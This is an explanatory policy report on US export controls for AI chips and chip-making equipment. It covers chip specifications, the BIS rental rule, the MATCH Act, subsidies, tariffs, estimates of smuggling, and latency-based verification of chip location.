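Nvidia did not weaken the H20's memory. The 2022 rule had explicitly excluded connections to working memory from the 600-gigabyte limit, and BIS did not add a memory limit for these chips in 2023. The H20 can read about 4 terabytes per second from its high-bandwidth memory, more than the H100 can. The table gives approximate figures for the fastest common version of each chip.

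| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (TB/s) | Licence needed under 2022 limits | Licence needed under 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 3.35 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 3.35 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | No | No |
| H200 | 15,824 | 900 | 4.8 | Yes | Yes |

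The H20 is a poor chip for ordinary training, since a developer would need almost seven of them to match the arithmetic speed of one H100. During inference, however, reading the model's weights from memory often takes longer than the arithmetic. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each. When serving a single user, an H20 could read all 70 gigabytes about 57 times a second and an H100 about 48 times, so the H20 could produce answers faster. But operators usually serve many users at once, which lets a chip read the weights once for all of them. With enough users, the arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and the H100 is much faster.

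The distinction between training and inference has also weakened since BIS first wrote these limits. Developers now train models partly by having them attempt many problems and rewarding the good attempts. Producing the attempts is inference, so a chip with fast memory is useful for this kind of training too.

### The H20 and H200 decisions

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory speed, link speed or a combination of the two. The requirement covered a specification missing from the 2023 rule, issued a year and a half earlier. A few months later the administration reversed the decision, partly, according to the news site Observer, because of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

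According to JD Supra, President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, an H100 with larger and faster memory, and that the US government would take 25% of the proceeds. The H200's total processing performance (TPP) is more than three times the 4,800 limit.

BIS put the decision into a rule on 15 January 2026. The rule changed how officials judge licence applications, but did not raise the limit above which a chip needs a licence. BIS now reviews applications case by case, instead of presuming a refusal, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The rule gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. According to *BIS Reverses Course*, an article by the data-centre hardware installer Introl, the MI325X can do 1,300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That gives it a TPP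 of 20,800, within 1% of the 21,000 limit.

BIS did include memory this time, but it seems to have set the limits to fit products the president had already agreed to let companies sell. Engineers can help write such a rule and tell officials what the chips will be good for. In this case, they probably had little say in whether China should get them.

Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US government approved licences for about 879,000 chips. If all of them had been H200s, they would have had nearly as much computing power as OpenAI's site in Abilene, one of the largest in the world. But a licence only permits a sale, so far fewer chips may have reached Chinese data centres. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported on 4 December 2026 that by late November Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under licence and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China. Nvidia had still earned $2.4 billion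 there from less advanced chips in the three months to October.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent one abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how this became common. In 2023 BIS barred companies from exporting advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly say whether that included renting out the chips' computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips. In January 2025 Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data centres over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He believed that Chinese companies, including TikTok's owner ByteDance, were behind a lot of it.

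BIS released a rule against this on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the main test. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a company headquartered in China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The rule can also apply to chips already in place if their owner starts to use them this way. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

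Dividing 12 million by 15,824 gives 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar figure of about 750. If 20,000 H100s could train GPT-4 in 39 days, as estimated earlier, 758 would need almost three years. DeepSeek reported using far fewer chip-hours to train V3, about 2.8 million on H800s, which 758 chips could supply in five months. The limit therefore prevents a company from renting enough chips in one place for the largest training runs, but a company willing to wait could still train a fairly strong model. As algorithms improve, the same number of chips will be able to train better models.

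BIS adds together the chips in "linked" data centres so that an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a customer's chips between two buildings. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that linked sites share resources, balance their workloads or copy data as a single system. It would be harder to catch a customer that rented 700 chips from each of several unrelated operators and combined the results itself, because no operator would see the whole run. The value of this part of the rule depends on the technical question of whether a developer can train a good model over the slow connections between such sites.

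The rule also faces legal doubts. BIS used to advise that its regulations didn't cover renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it authority over such services, apparently because it thought it lacked that authority. The House of Representatives voted 369–22 in January 2026 to close the rental loophole. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals, a claim that *BIS Buys a New Toaster* openly mocks. BIS attributed the new rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government was split over issuing it.

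### The bills in Congress

Congress may soon put some limits into law. Eastland reported that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last leader whose approval was needed, agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence act. Congress had not passed the act as of 4 December. It has passed a defence act every year for half a century, but the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and VOA notes that unfinished bills would then have to start again.

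Of the three bills, the AI Overwatch Act deals with chip performance. For at least 18 months, it would block China and other countries of concern from buying chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which came after the H200. It also includes measures to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres. The other two bills are the MATCH Act, which covers chip-making equipment, and the Chip Security Act, which covers tracking exported chips.

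The politics had changed quickly, and Congress did not need a new technical argument to get tougher on Nvidia. A year earlier, Nvidia had led a successful effort, with White House support, to keep the Gain AI Act out of the same annual act. The Gain AI Act would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips. Then in November 2026, Huang resigned for 11 days amid a scandal involving an executive at a customer under investigation for export violations.

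If the bill becomes law, its definitions will matter more than those in a BIS rule, because officials can revise a rule in months but Congress may not return to a subject for years. A definition based on TPP alone would encourage chipmakers to design another chip like the H20, which stayed under the TPP limit but had high memory bandwidth.

### Who does the work

A regulatory policy team at BIS writes the text of the rules. BIS engineers and licensing officers advise on what a chip can do and assess individual license applications. The bureau also consults technical advisory committees, where industry experts comment on proposed controls. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), these committees helped extensively to revise the 2022 limits into the 2023 ones.

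Outside the bureau, congressional staff turn a phrase such as "as capable as a Blackwell" into legal language, and analysts at think tanks such as RAND write memos for staff and officials. Most of the jobs are probably in companies. Chip makers, cloud providers and law firms need people who can work out whether a particular sale is legal, and they will need more after the November rule.

A Senate office might ask a think-tank analyst whether a draft limit would work. The analyst would list every AI chip on the market with its TPP, area, link speed and memory speed, and mark the ones the draft would cover. The more valuable step is to look, as a chip designer would, for the most useful chip that would still be legal. Under the 2023 limits, that chip has reduced arithmetic performance but keeps its memory, which makes it close to an H20. The analyst might then propose a memory limit and check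 what else it would cover. A TPP limit of 2,000 would have covered the H20, but also several graphics cards for video games. The result might be a two-page memo with a table and replacement wording.

A compliance specialist at a server supplier does similar calculations with less freedom. If a data centre in Johor wants to rent eight-chip H100 servers to a Chinese company, the 95th server raises their combined TPP from 11.9 million to just over 12 million. The specialist also has to find out who owns the customer and whether it is training models for somebody else. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about the prohibited use.

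The 2022 rule shows how much demand there can be for people who understand both export law and semiconductors. Thea Kendler (2022), the official in charge of export administration, said that BIS had received more than 100 written questions by the day it formally published the rule. One commenter told BIS that only a small group with expertise in both subjects could fully understand the rule, so smaller companies would either break it unknowingly or stop legal trade. BIS disagreed that the group was so small, but simplified the calculation.

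In 2023 BIS also asked the public whether a set of up to about 256 AI chips could be designed to communicate quickly among themselves but exchange no more than 1 gigabyte per second with the outside. Such a product could train small and medium models but would be hard to join into a large cluster, and BIS suggested that it might exempt such products from the controls. Generalists can debate the merits of this idea, but they need a chip designer to tell them what the design would cost and how a buyer might get around the bandwidth limit.

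### Do the controls reduce AI risk?

BIS imposed the controls for national security reasons. In 2022 it said that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to monitor its citizens. These aims overlap only partly with preventing an AI catastrophe. A modest AI system that improves an army's logistics is a serious national security concern but has little bearing on the risk of human extinction. Export rules also would not stop a developer in California from building an AI system it cannot control, because the developer needs no export licence for its chips. Someone who takes up this work to reduce catastrophic risks therefore needs a further reason to think it will do so.

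The most common safety argument for export controls is that they lengthen the lead of American developers, giving them time to test their systems properly before release. The compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so as a rough estimate, developers restricted to a tenth of the compute would be about 17 months behind the trend. This probably overstates the effect, because developers who are short of chips work harder on efficiency and can learn from published research. More importantly, American companies also compete with one another, so a year's lead over DeepSeek does little for safety if OpenAI and Anthropic each think the other is only a month behind.

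A related argument is that if few countries have enough chips to train the most capable systems, fewer governments are needed to regulate all the developers of those systems. I expect this would help most if the United States had strict rules for its own developers. Without such rules, the controls mainly determine which unregulated companies lead.

The main argument against the controls is that they speed up the development of a Chinese chip industry. Chinese companies that cannot rely on Nvidia have a reason to buy from Huawei, and their money pays for Huawei to improve. One member of Congress passed on a version of this warning in comments on the 2022 rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, made a similar case for allowing exports when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) announced the H200 policy, which he said would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". China wanted its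 own chips long before 2022, so the controls can only have changed how quickly it develops them. If they did speed up that development, the United States gained a lead now but will have less influence later, because it cannot attach conditions to chips that China makes for itself.

The controls may also make the rivalry more dangerous. A government that believes its opponent is trying to hold it back has less reason to share safety research or accept inspections, and more reason to rush. This effect is plausible but very hard to measure, since the two countries had many other reasons to distrust each other.

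Effective controls also concentrate power in the few companies that keep full access to the best chips and in the government that decides who else may have them. The 25% fee makes this worse because it gives the government a financial interest in approving sales it is supposed to judge on security grounds.

The best argument for the limits seems to be that they give American developers a longer lead, but the value of that lead depends on what developers do with the time, which BIS does not control. The case for chip limits is therefore much stronger as national-security policy than as a way to prevent an AI catastrophe.

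The two aims might lead to different rules for rentals. When a Chinese company rents chips in a Malaysian data centre, the chips' owner can see how much the company uses and cut it off. That control is lost if the chips are in a Chinese data centre. Someone concerned mainly with catastrophic risk might prefer to let Chinese companies rent large clusters on condition that they test their models for dangerous abilities. BIS could try this, since the November rule requires a licence for large rentals rather than banning them. BIS's published conditions for the H200 include customer screening by the buyer and independent tests of the chip's performance and security, neither of which assesses the models that the buyer will train.

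## Policy on chip-making equipment, domestic factories and imports

Limits on chip sales give China a reason to make its own AI chips, and how soon it succeeds depends largely on machines it still buys from abroad. Congress is close to tightening the rules on those machines through the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, one of three chip bills that its leaders have agreed to add to the annual defence act. The bill is meant to hold Dutch and Japanese toolmakers to the restrictions that American ones already face. Much of the argument about the bill concerns engineering questions, such as what a factory can do with an old machine and how long it can keep the machine running without the company that built it.

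### What the machines do

A factory builds a chip in layers, repeating a few operations hundreds of times. A deposition machine covers the silicon disc with a thin film. A lithography machine, or scanner, projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating on top of the film. An etching machine then removes the film where the pattern leaves it uncovered.

The narrowest line a scanner can print in one exposure is roughly

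line width = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can use, and k depends on the factory's process but cannot fall below 0.25 for dense patterns. ASML's most advanced scanners use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Its standard EUV models have an aperture of 0.33, and its newest have one of 0.55. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The best of these, immersion scanners, put water between the lens and the disc, which raises the aperture to 1.35. If k is 0.28, a standard EUV scanner can print lines 11 nanometres wide, while an immersion scanner can print lines about 40 nanometres wide.

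The Dutch government has kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019, so Chinese factories use multiple patterning to make finer lines with immersion scanners. In one version, the factory prints a set of lines, deposits a film on their sides and etches away the original lines, which leaves two thin lines for each thick one. Doing this twice reduces 40-nanometre lines to about 10 nanometres. Most of the extra steps use deposition and etching machines, so export controls on scanners alone cover only part of the method.

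Every added step can ruin the chip. If each one spoiled 1% of the chips, 69 added steps would halve the yield. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites industry insiders who put the yield from making advanced chips this way at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%. At those yields, a standard disc with room for about 60 chips the size of an H100 would produce about 24 working chips instead of 48.

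### Why servicing matters

ASML makes most of the world's DUV scanners and all of its EUV ones. Japan's Tokyo Electron and the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research are among the leaders in deposition and etching, and KLA, also American, leads in inspection. New competitors are rare because building the machines takes decades of accumulated know-how and thousands of specialised parts, and because a factory that tries an unproven machine risks ruining every wafer the machine processes.

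Chip factories also need their equipment suppliers after buying the machines. ASML and Tokyo Electron station full-time staff at their customers' factories to calibrate machines and replace worn parts, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. American toolmakers may not do this at Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but the Dutch and Japanese companies still can, even for machines they could no longer sell there. The MATCH Act's supporters want to close this gap. Some experts told ChinaTalk that without servicing, all the machines would stop working within a year. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) predicts a milder effect, with yields declining within 12 to 18 months.

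Both forecasts may be too confident. The engineers who service these machines in China are mostly Chinese, hired locally, and would remain if their employers left. Parts would be harder to secure. A DUV scanner's lasers wear out, and replacements come from Cymer, which ASML owns, or Gigaphoton in Japan. A Chinese firm, Beijing RSLaser, might be able to supply them instead, and a market in unauthorised parts already exists. ChinaTalk concludes that nobody really knows how this would turn out.

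Chinese factories have gone on making advanced chips since Applied Materials, Lam and KLA withdrew their engineers, so losing a supplier's service does not always stop production. But Japanese and Chinese firms could partly fill in for those American companies, whereas no other firm can easily fill in for ASML. The American withdrawal is therefore better evidence about the effect of losing service on etching machines than on scanners.

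### How the MATCH Act would work

The act first requires US officials to list the "chokepoint" machines that China cannot adequately make for itself and the Chinese factories that produce advanced chips. The officials then ask the Dutch, Japanese and other supplier governments to adopt matching controls. If a government has not done so by a deadline, the Commerce Department must extend American controls to that country's companies.

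The table compares the bill as introduced, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), with the version prepared for a House committee later that month, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

| | As introduced, 2 April 2026 | Committee version, late April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
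| Time to list machines and factories | 60 days | 90 days |
| Time for allies to adopt controls | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Sales to listed factories | Denied | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at listed factories | Licence needed, policy of denial | Licence needed |
| Expiry | After 5 years | After 5 years |

Zhang (2026) reported in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* that, in late November, the Senate's version still had the shorter deadline and the policy of denying service licences. Negotiators then softened it. Eastland reported on 4 December that toolmakers would need US permission to service restricted machines but would not face an outright ban. Congressional leaders had not yet released the final text. Hindustan Times reported an eight-month deadline for allies, which matches the committee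 version's 240 days. If the president signed the act at the end of December, that deadline would fall in late August 2027.

The effect of the servicing change will depend on how officials judge applications, because a licence requirement is a ban in practice if they refuse nearly everyone. The committee version is unclear about the standard they must apply. In most places it requires only a licence for servicing, but one clause requires officials to certify that they review service applications "under the same standard", just after a clause that sets a presumption of denial for sales.

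The bill reaches foreign companies through the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. It also covers every foreign machine with any controlled American content, and every machine containing a chip that was presumably designed or made with American tools. Almost all modern machines contain such a chip. The Commerce Department could also act indirectly by restricting what foreign toolmakers do with essential American components.

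ChinaTalk says the act would make American controls nearly permanent, because a future president could not undo them alone. But both House texts would expire after five years. That may be long enough to matter for AI, but a Chinese toolmaker could plan for the expiry.

The allies object strongly. In September 2024 the Netherlands began requiring its own export licenses for two older ASML scanners, the 1970i and 1980i, matching a restriction Washington had already imposed alone, according to Asia Financial's *China Slates US After Dutch Bow to ASML Chip Curbs Pressure*. This time the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, is working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill, and says the government will ask Washington not to enforce it if it passes, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet. The EU's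 trade chief, Maros Sefcovic, said controls between allies must be "agreed, not imposed", according to The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*.

ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, and its finance chief, Roger Dassen, has estimated that a full ban on servicing could cut its revenue by 14–15%. The company therefore has a financial motive to say that controls will backfire, though it could still be right.

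### What China can make already

Chinese companies bought many machines while they could. Hindustan Times cites one estimate that the number of DUV machines in their factories has more than doubled since late 2023, to 340 or more. IO+ reports that two memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, have stockpiled enough to expand for three years. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, uses its DUV machines to produce AI processors such as Huawei's Ascend 950.

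By a rough calculation, SMIC may not need many more scanners to make millions of large processors a year. If an immersion scanner makes 200 exposures an hour for 16 hours a day, and each wafer needs 40 exposures, the scanner can handle 80 wafers a day. With 24 working chips on each wafer, one machine could produce about 700,000 large processors a year. These assumptions are illustrative, and not every DUV machine is accurate enough. But even if the estimate is several times too high, a few dozen good scanners would be enough for millions of processors a year.

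China's output appears to be much lower. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Nvidia was shipping millions. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and his figure is now old. If scanners aren't limiting Huawei's output, something else must be, such as low yields, phone chips taking up factory capacity, or the supply of memory.

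Memory is a likely candidate for the bottleneck in China's AI chip production. To make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a factory has to etch holes in the silicon for vertical wires, then thin and stack the chips without breaking them. Huawei announced in September 2025 that the Ascend 950 would use HBM of its own design, so China can make some, but the announcement did not show how much or at what yield. Epoch AI's sales model suggests that China has stockpiled foreign HBM, which would hide a shortage until the stockpile ran out. An analyst forecasting China's AI chip production in 2027 would probably learn more from CXMT's stacking yields than from another count of SMIC's scanners.

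China has difficulty making better chips as well as more of them. David Dai of the broker Bernstein told Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the machines they have. Huawei can compensate by using more chips in each system, but this takes more electricity and memory.

### Which machines are indispensable?

Under the MATCH Act, a machine counts as a chokepoint if no country of concern makes it in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. Officials applying this test have to decide what "comparable" and "high volume" mean for dozens of kinds of machine. Under the committee version of the bill, they also consider components, including light sources, optics and the electrostatic chucks that hold a silicon wafer in place.

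Scanners are the easiest case. The Tom's Hardware article *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* lists ASML's NXT:2000i class and Nikon's NSR-S631E among the machines affected, and reports no Chinese equivalent for volume production. The Chinese toolmaker SMEE has the SSA/800-10W scanner, but nobody has confirmed that a factory uses it in production.

China's progress in etching and deposition is harder to judge. ChinaTalk considers Chinese machines good enough, or nearly good enough, for advanced chips, though they may be slower and China may not be able to build enough of them quickly. Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of China's equipment purchases rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. That average could combine a large share in etching with almost none in lithography, so it is a poor basis for predicting when China will be self-sufficient.

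The wording of the list has changed as people argued over such cases. The bill as introduced covered every immersion scanner, whatever its accuracy, along with machines for cryogenic etching, cobalt deposition and through-silicon vias, the vertical connections used in HBM. An amendment dropped the blanket ban on cryogenic etching machines, which etch at very low temperatures and are useful mainly for flash memory. The committee version refers instead to entries in the US control list, and for one entry it requires officials to ignore one parameter, so someone has to know which machines that parameter would have exempted.

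Supporters of a broad list argue that companies can move machines between factories. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports that lawmakers want to stop Chinese companies from buying equipment for an older factory and later using it in an advanced one. This is a weakness in rules that cover individual factories. The drawback of a broad list is that China could not expand its production of 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, without new DUV machines. China makes about two-thirds of the world's supply of these chips.

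China has probably bought enough scanners for its AI processors, so for AI, the rules on servicing may matter more than the sales ban. But refusing service is risky. If ASML leaves, a Chinese lithography company could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to learn how they work, and a factory with hundreds of scanners could strip some for parts to keep the best ones running. The permission requirement would let officials weigh these risks, if they have the expertise and are willing to approve some applications.

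Controls on chip-making equipment are meant to reduce AI risk in the same way as chip limits, but they take longer to work. Limits on the chips China can buy stay effective only while it cannot make many of its own. The main objection to chip limits also applies here, since the MATCH Act may speed up Chinese toolmaking. The evidence so far supports controls on scanners and machines for making HBM much more strongly than controls on all chip-making equipment.

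### Subsidies under the CHIPS Act

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to subsidise chip factories in the United States and created a 25% tax credit, which Congress raised to 35% in 2025. The Commerce Department awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion for its factories in Arizona. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC showed the first disc of Blackwell processors made there.

The discs still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, and nearly all the HBM came from South Korea. The department also awarded SK Hynix up to $458 million for a memory-packaging plant in Indiana, but the company did not plan to begin production there until 2028. The act has brought one step of AI chip production to the United States but has not made the country self-sufficient.

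Subsidies for domestic chip factories relate to AI risk most clearly through Taiwan. If a war or blockade stopped TSMC's factories there, AI developers would lose most of their supply of new chips, and governments might act rashly to secure what was left. Factories in Arizona reduce that danger slightly. They do little to help the United States regulate AI chips, because it already has authority over Nvidia's designs and over foreign factories that use American equipment. Companies that take the subsidies must also limit their expansion in China for ten years, which works like a small export control.

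More factories could also make compute cheaper and more plentiful, which people worried about the speed of AI progress may not want. A programme officer who hopes to reduce AI risk could try to attach conditions to the money, for example that a factory's customers build security features into their chips. But the CHIPS Act awards were designed mainly to create jobs and secure supply, so this would have been an unusual request.

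### Tariffs on imported chips

The Trump administration opened an investigation into chip imports in April 2025, and in August the president threatened a tariff of about 100%, with an exemption for companies that built factories in the United States. In January 2026 he imposed a much narrower tariff of 25% on certain advanced AI chips, including the H200, and exempted chips for American data centres.

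H200s going from Taiwan to China had to enter the United States for testing, so the tariff gave the government a way to collect the 25% share of sales that Trump had announced a month earlier. The tariff had little effect on where companies made chips. The threat of a broad tariff may have had more, since TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona from $65 billion to $165 billion in March 2025, when Trump was already talking about chip tariffs. But TSMC also had American customers who wanted more chips, so it is unclear how much of the increase the threat caused.

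Even a 25% tariff without exemptions would barely slow AI. A developer with a fixed budget would get 20% fewer chips, which would delay it by less than two months if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year. Developers might also put more data centres abroad, where American officials would find them harder to inspect. A hardware specialist has no good reason to work on tariffs to reduce AI risk, except perhaps to warn against a tariff design that drives data centres overseas.

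### The jobs

Process engineers have the scarcest knowledge for this work. Suppose ASML applied to replace the laser of a scanner in a SMIC factory that makes 28-nanometre chips for cars. An engineer advising BIS would ask how precisely the scanner can align one exposure with the next, since multiple patterning depends on that, which etching and deposition machines the factory has, and whether SMIC could move the scanner to a line that makes Ascend processors. BIS might sensibly allow the laser but refuse a software update that improves alignment. The bill's definition of servicing covers both, along with training, remote advice and "process adjustments", so an official could treat them differently only by attaching conditions to the licence.

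Supply-chain analysts at think tanks, research firms and government agencies use customs records, company accounts and conversations with engineers to estimate how many chip-making machines China has and what it makes with them. In the United States, the MATCH Act would give work to the departments of State, Defense and Energy as well as to BIS. Subsidy programmes employ people with different skills to judge whether a company's costs and schedule are plausible and whether it would have built the factory without the subsidy.

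Governments outside the US make many of the important decisions. The Dutch foreign ministry handles policy on ASML's exports, and Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry does the same for Tokyo Electron. Taiwan's economics ministry controls exports of its chip technology. The European Commission runs the EU's chip subsidies and is negotiating with Washington over the MATCH Act. If the act passes, these governments will have some months to decide whether to write matching controls and which machines to include. Dutch officials can draw on people who know ASML's scanners far better than anyone at BIS, although many of those people work for ASML. An independent lithography engineer in The Hague could therefore have more influence over this part of the supply chain than another analyst in Washington.

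## Checking where exported chips are

Export rules determine who may buy an AI chip, but officials have no reliable way to learn where a chip ends up once it has left the United States. A company in Malaysia, for example, can import servers legally and resell them to China. Location verification, or checking that a chip is where its owner says it is, would make such resales harder to hide. In April 2024, Brass and Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) published a study of how to do it. By December 2026, Nvidia had said it would require some foreign customers to use location-checking software, and Congress was close to passing a law on the subject.

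### How many chips smugglers move

In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, who wrote the 2023 career review, describes the usual smuggling route. A shell company or distributor in a third country legally imports the chips, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears. One shipment may contain a handful of chips or 10,000.

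Nobody knows how many controlled chips are smuggled into China. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (May 2025) previewed a study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which estimated that smugglers took about 100,000 into the country in 2024. The published study's central estimate was about 140,000. The uncertainty is much larger than the gap between these estimates, since different assumptions in the preview's model gave results from tens of thousands to one million. If all 140,000 chips were H100s, they would be enough for seven clusters that could each train GPT-4 in 39 days. Grunewald guessed that smuggled chips supply between a tenth and a half of China's capacity to train AI models.

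Press investigations give a rough check on how many chips are smuggled. The Financial Times found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had secretly reached China in three months. At the H100 prices estimated earlier, that is 31,000 to 40,000 chips, or 125,000 to 160,000 a year at that rate. The true number could be lower because smugglers probably charge more than the normal price, or higher because journalists miss some shipments.

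Investigators have traced far fewer chips individually. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that C4ADS, a nonprofit, followed $13.4 million of Nvidia processors along regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025, or about 500 chips at H100 prices. C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American and Singaporean authorities are investigating over suspected diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang said Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's GPUs.

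Other cases suggest that large diversions happen. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Later in the year, Bloomberg reported finding Nvidia's Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre. The server maker Gigabyte then confirmed that the servers had first gone to a customer in Malaysia, according to Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*.

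### How the delay check works

Brass and Aarne compared several ways of locating a chip in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* and preferred one based on the speed of light. It works like this:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge, such as a random number that it has not used before.
2. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
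3. The landmark checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from that particular chip, and records how long the exchange took.
4. Half of that time, multiplied by the speed of light in optical fibre, gives the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light in fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

maximum distance in km = round trip in milliseconds ÷ 2 × 200

If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the landmark.

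The chip is usually much closer than this limit, because data takes indirect routes and waits at switches along the way. In an example from Brass and Aarne, a message from Moscow to a server in New York might travel 11,050 kilometres to cover a distance of 7,500. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow one could come from a distant chip or from a close one with a bad connection. A round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is nine times as far from Seoul. A delay of 356 milliseconds sets a limit of 35,600 kilometres, which is farther than the distance between any two places on Earth, so a reply that slow can't rule out any location.

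Brass and Aarne give the example of a chip sold to a Japanese company, with the nearest landmark in Osaka. If the chip is in Tokyo, a message takes 4.665 milliseconds each way, so the chip must be within 933 kilometres of Osaka, which rules out China. If the company has resold the chip to a data centre in Shanghai, a message takes 24.24 milliseconds each way, so the chip could be anywhere within 4,848 kilometres of Osaka. That area includes all of Japan as well as Shanghai, so the check can't show which country the chip is in, and an official then has to investigate.

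Some signals can travel faster than light does in fibre, so a cautious official could use the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 kilometres per millisecond, which no signal can exceed. But the limit for the chip that really is in Tokyo would then rise to 1,400 kilometres, just far enough to include Shanghai. Brass and Aarne expect that perhaps more than half of correctly located chips would fail this stricter check.

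A landmark close to a restricted country can confirm that a chip is outside that country only if the chip replies very quickly. A landmark in Gdansk, Poland, is about 100 kilometres from Russian territory in Kaliningrad, so the reply must take less than a millisecond. Singapore is almost 2,000 kilometres from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, so a landmark there could clear any chip that replies within 19 milliseconds. This makes the method better suited to Malaysia and Singapore, which many smuggled chips pass through, than to Taiwan or South Korea.

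An unsigned implementation plan, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, adds the practical steps. The landmarks first exchange timed messages to measure how delay relates to distance on local networks. The chip's owner has to set the data centre's firewall to let the challenges through. Each landmark then takes about 20 measurements and keeps the fastest, because congestion can only slow a reply down. Using several landmarks narrows the chip's position to the area where their circles overlap. Officials would repeat the check over hours or days before treating a chip as suspicious.

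The plan cites research that located computers to within about 100 kilometres, using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States. That is precise enough to tell Malaysia from China. But networks in Southeast Asia may be less regular than those in Europe, and according to the plan, accuracy in the permitted countries still needs testing.

### Why GPS will not do

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is accurate to a few metres outdoors, but its signals often cannot get through data centre walls, and AI chips have little room for an antenna. More importantly, a GPS receiver reports its own position, so the official has to trust equipment in the owner's hands, whereas the delay check is timed by the official's own clock. Civilian GPS signals are also unencrypted and easy to fake. Brass and Aarne cite one demonstration that cost about $200, and another in which University of Texas researchers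 steered a yacht off course without its instruments showing anything wrong.

GPS might still be a useful supplement near borders. Europe's Galileo satellites send authenticated signals that are harder to fake, and a data centre could install an antenna to receive them.

### What it would cost

IAPS roughly estimated that each landmark would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Brass and Aarne thought a few dozen would be enough to check that chips were not in restricted countries, and that they would cost less than $1 million in total over several years.

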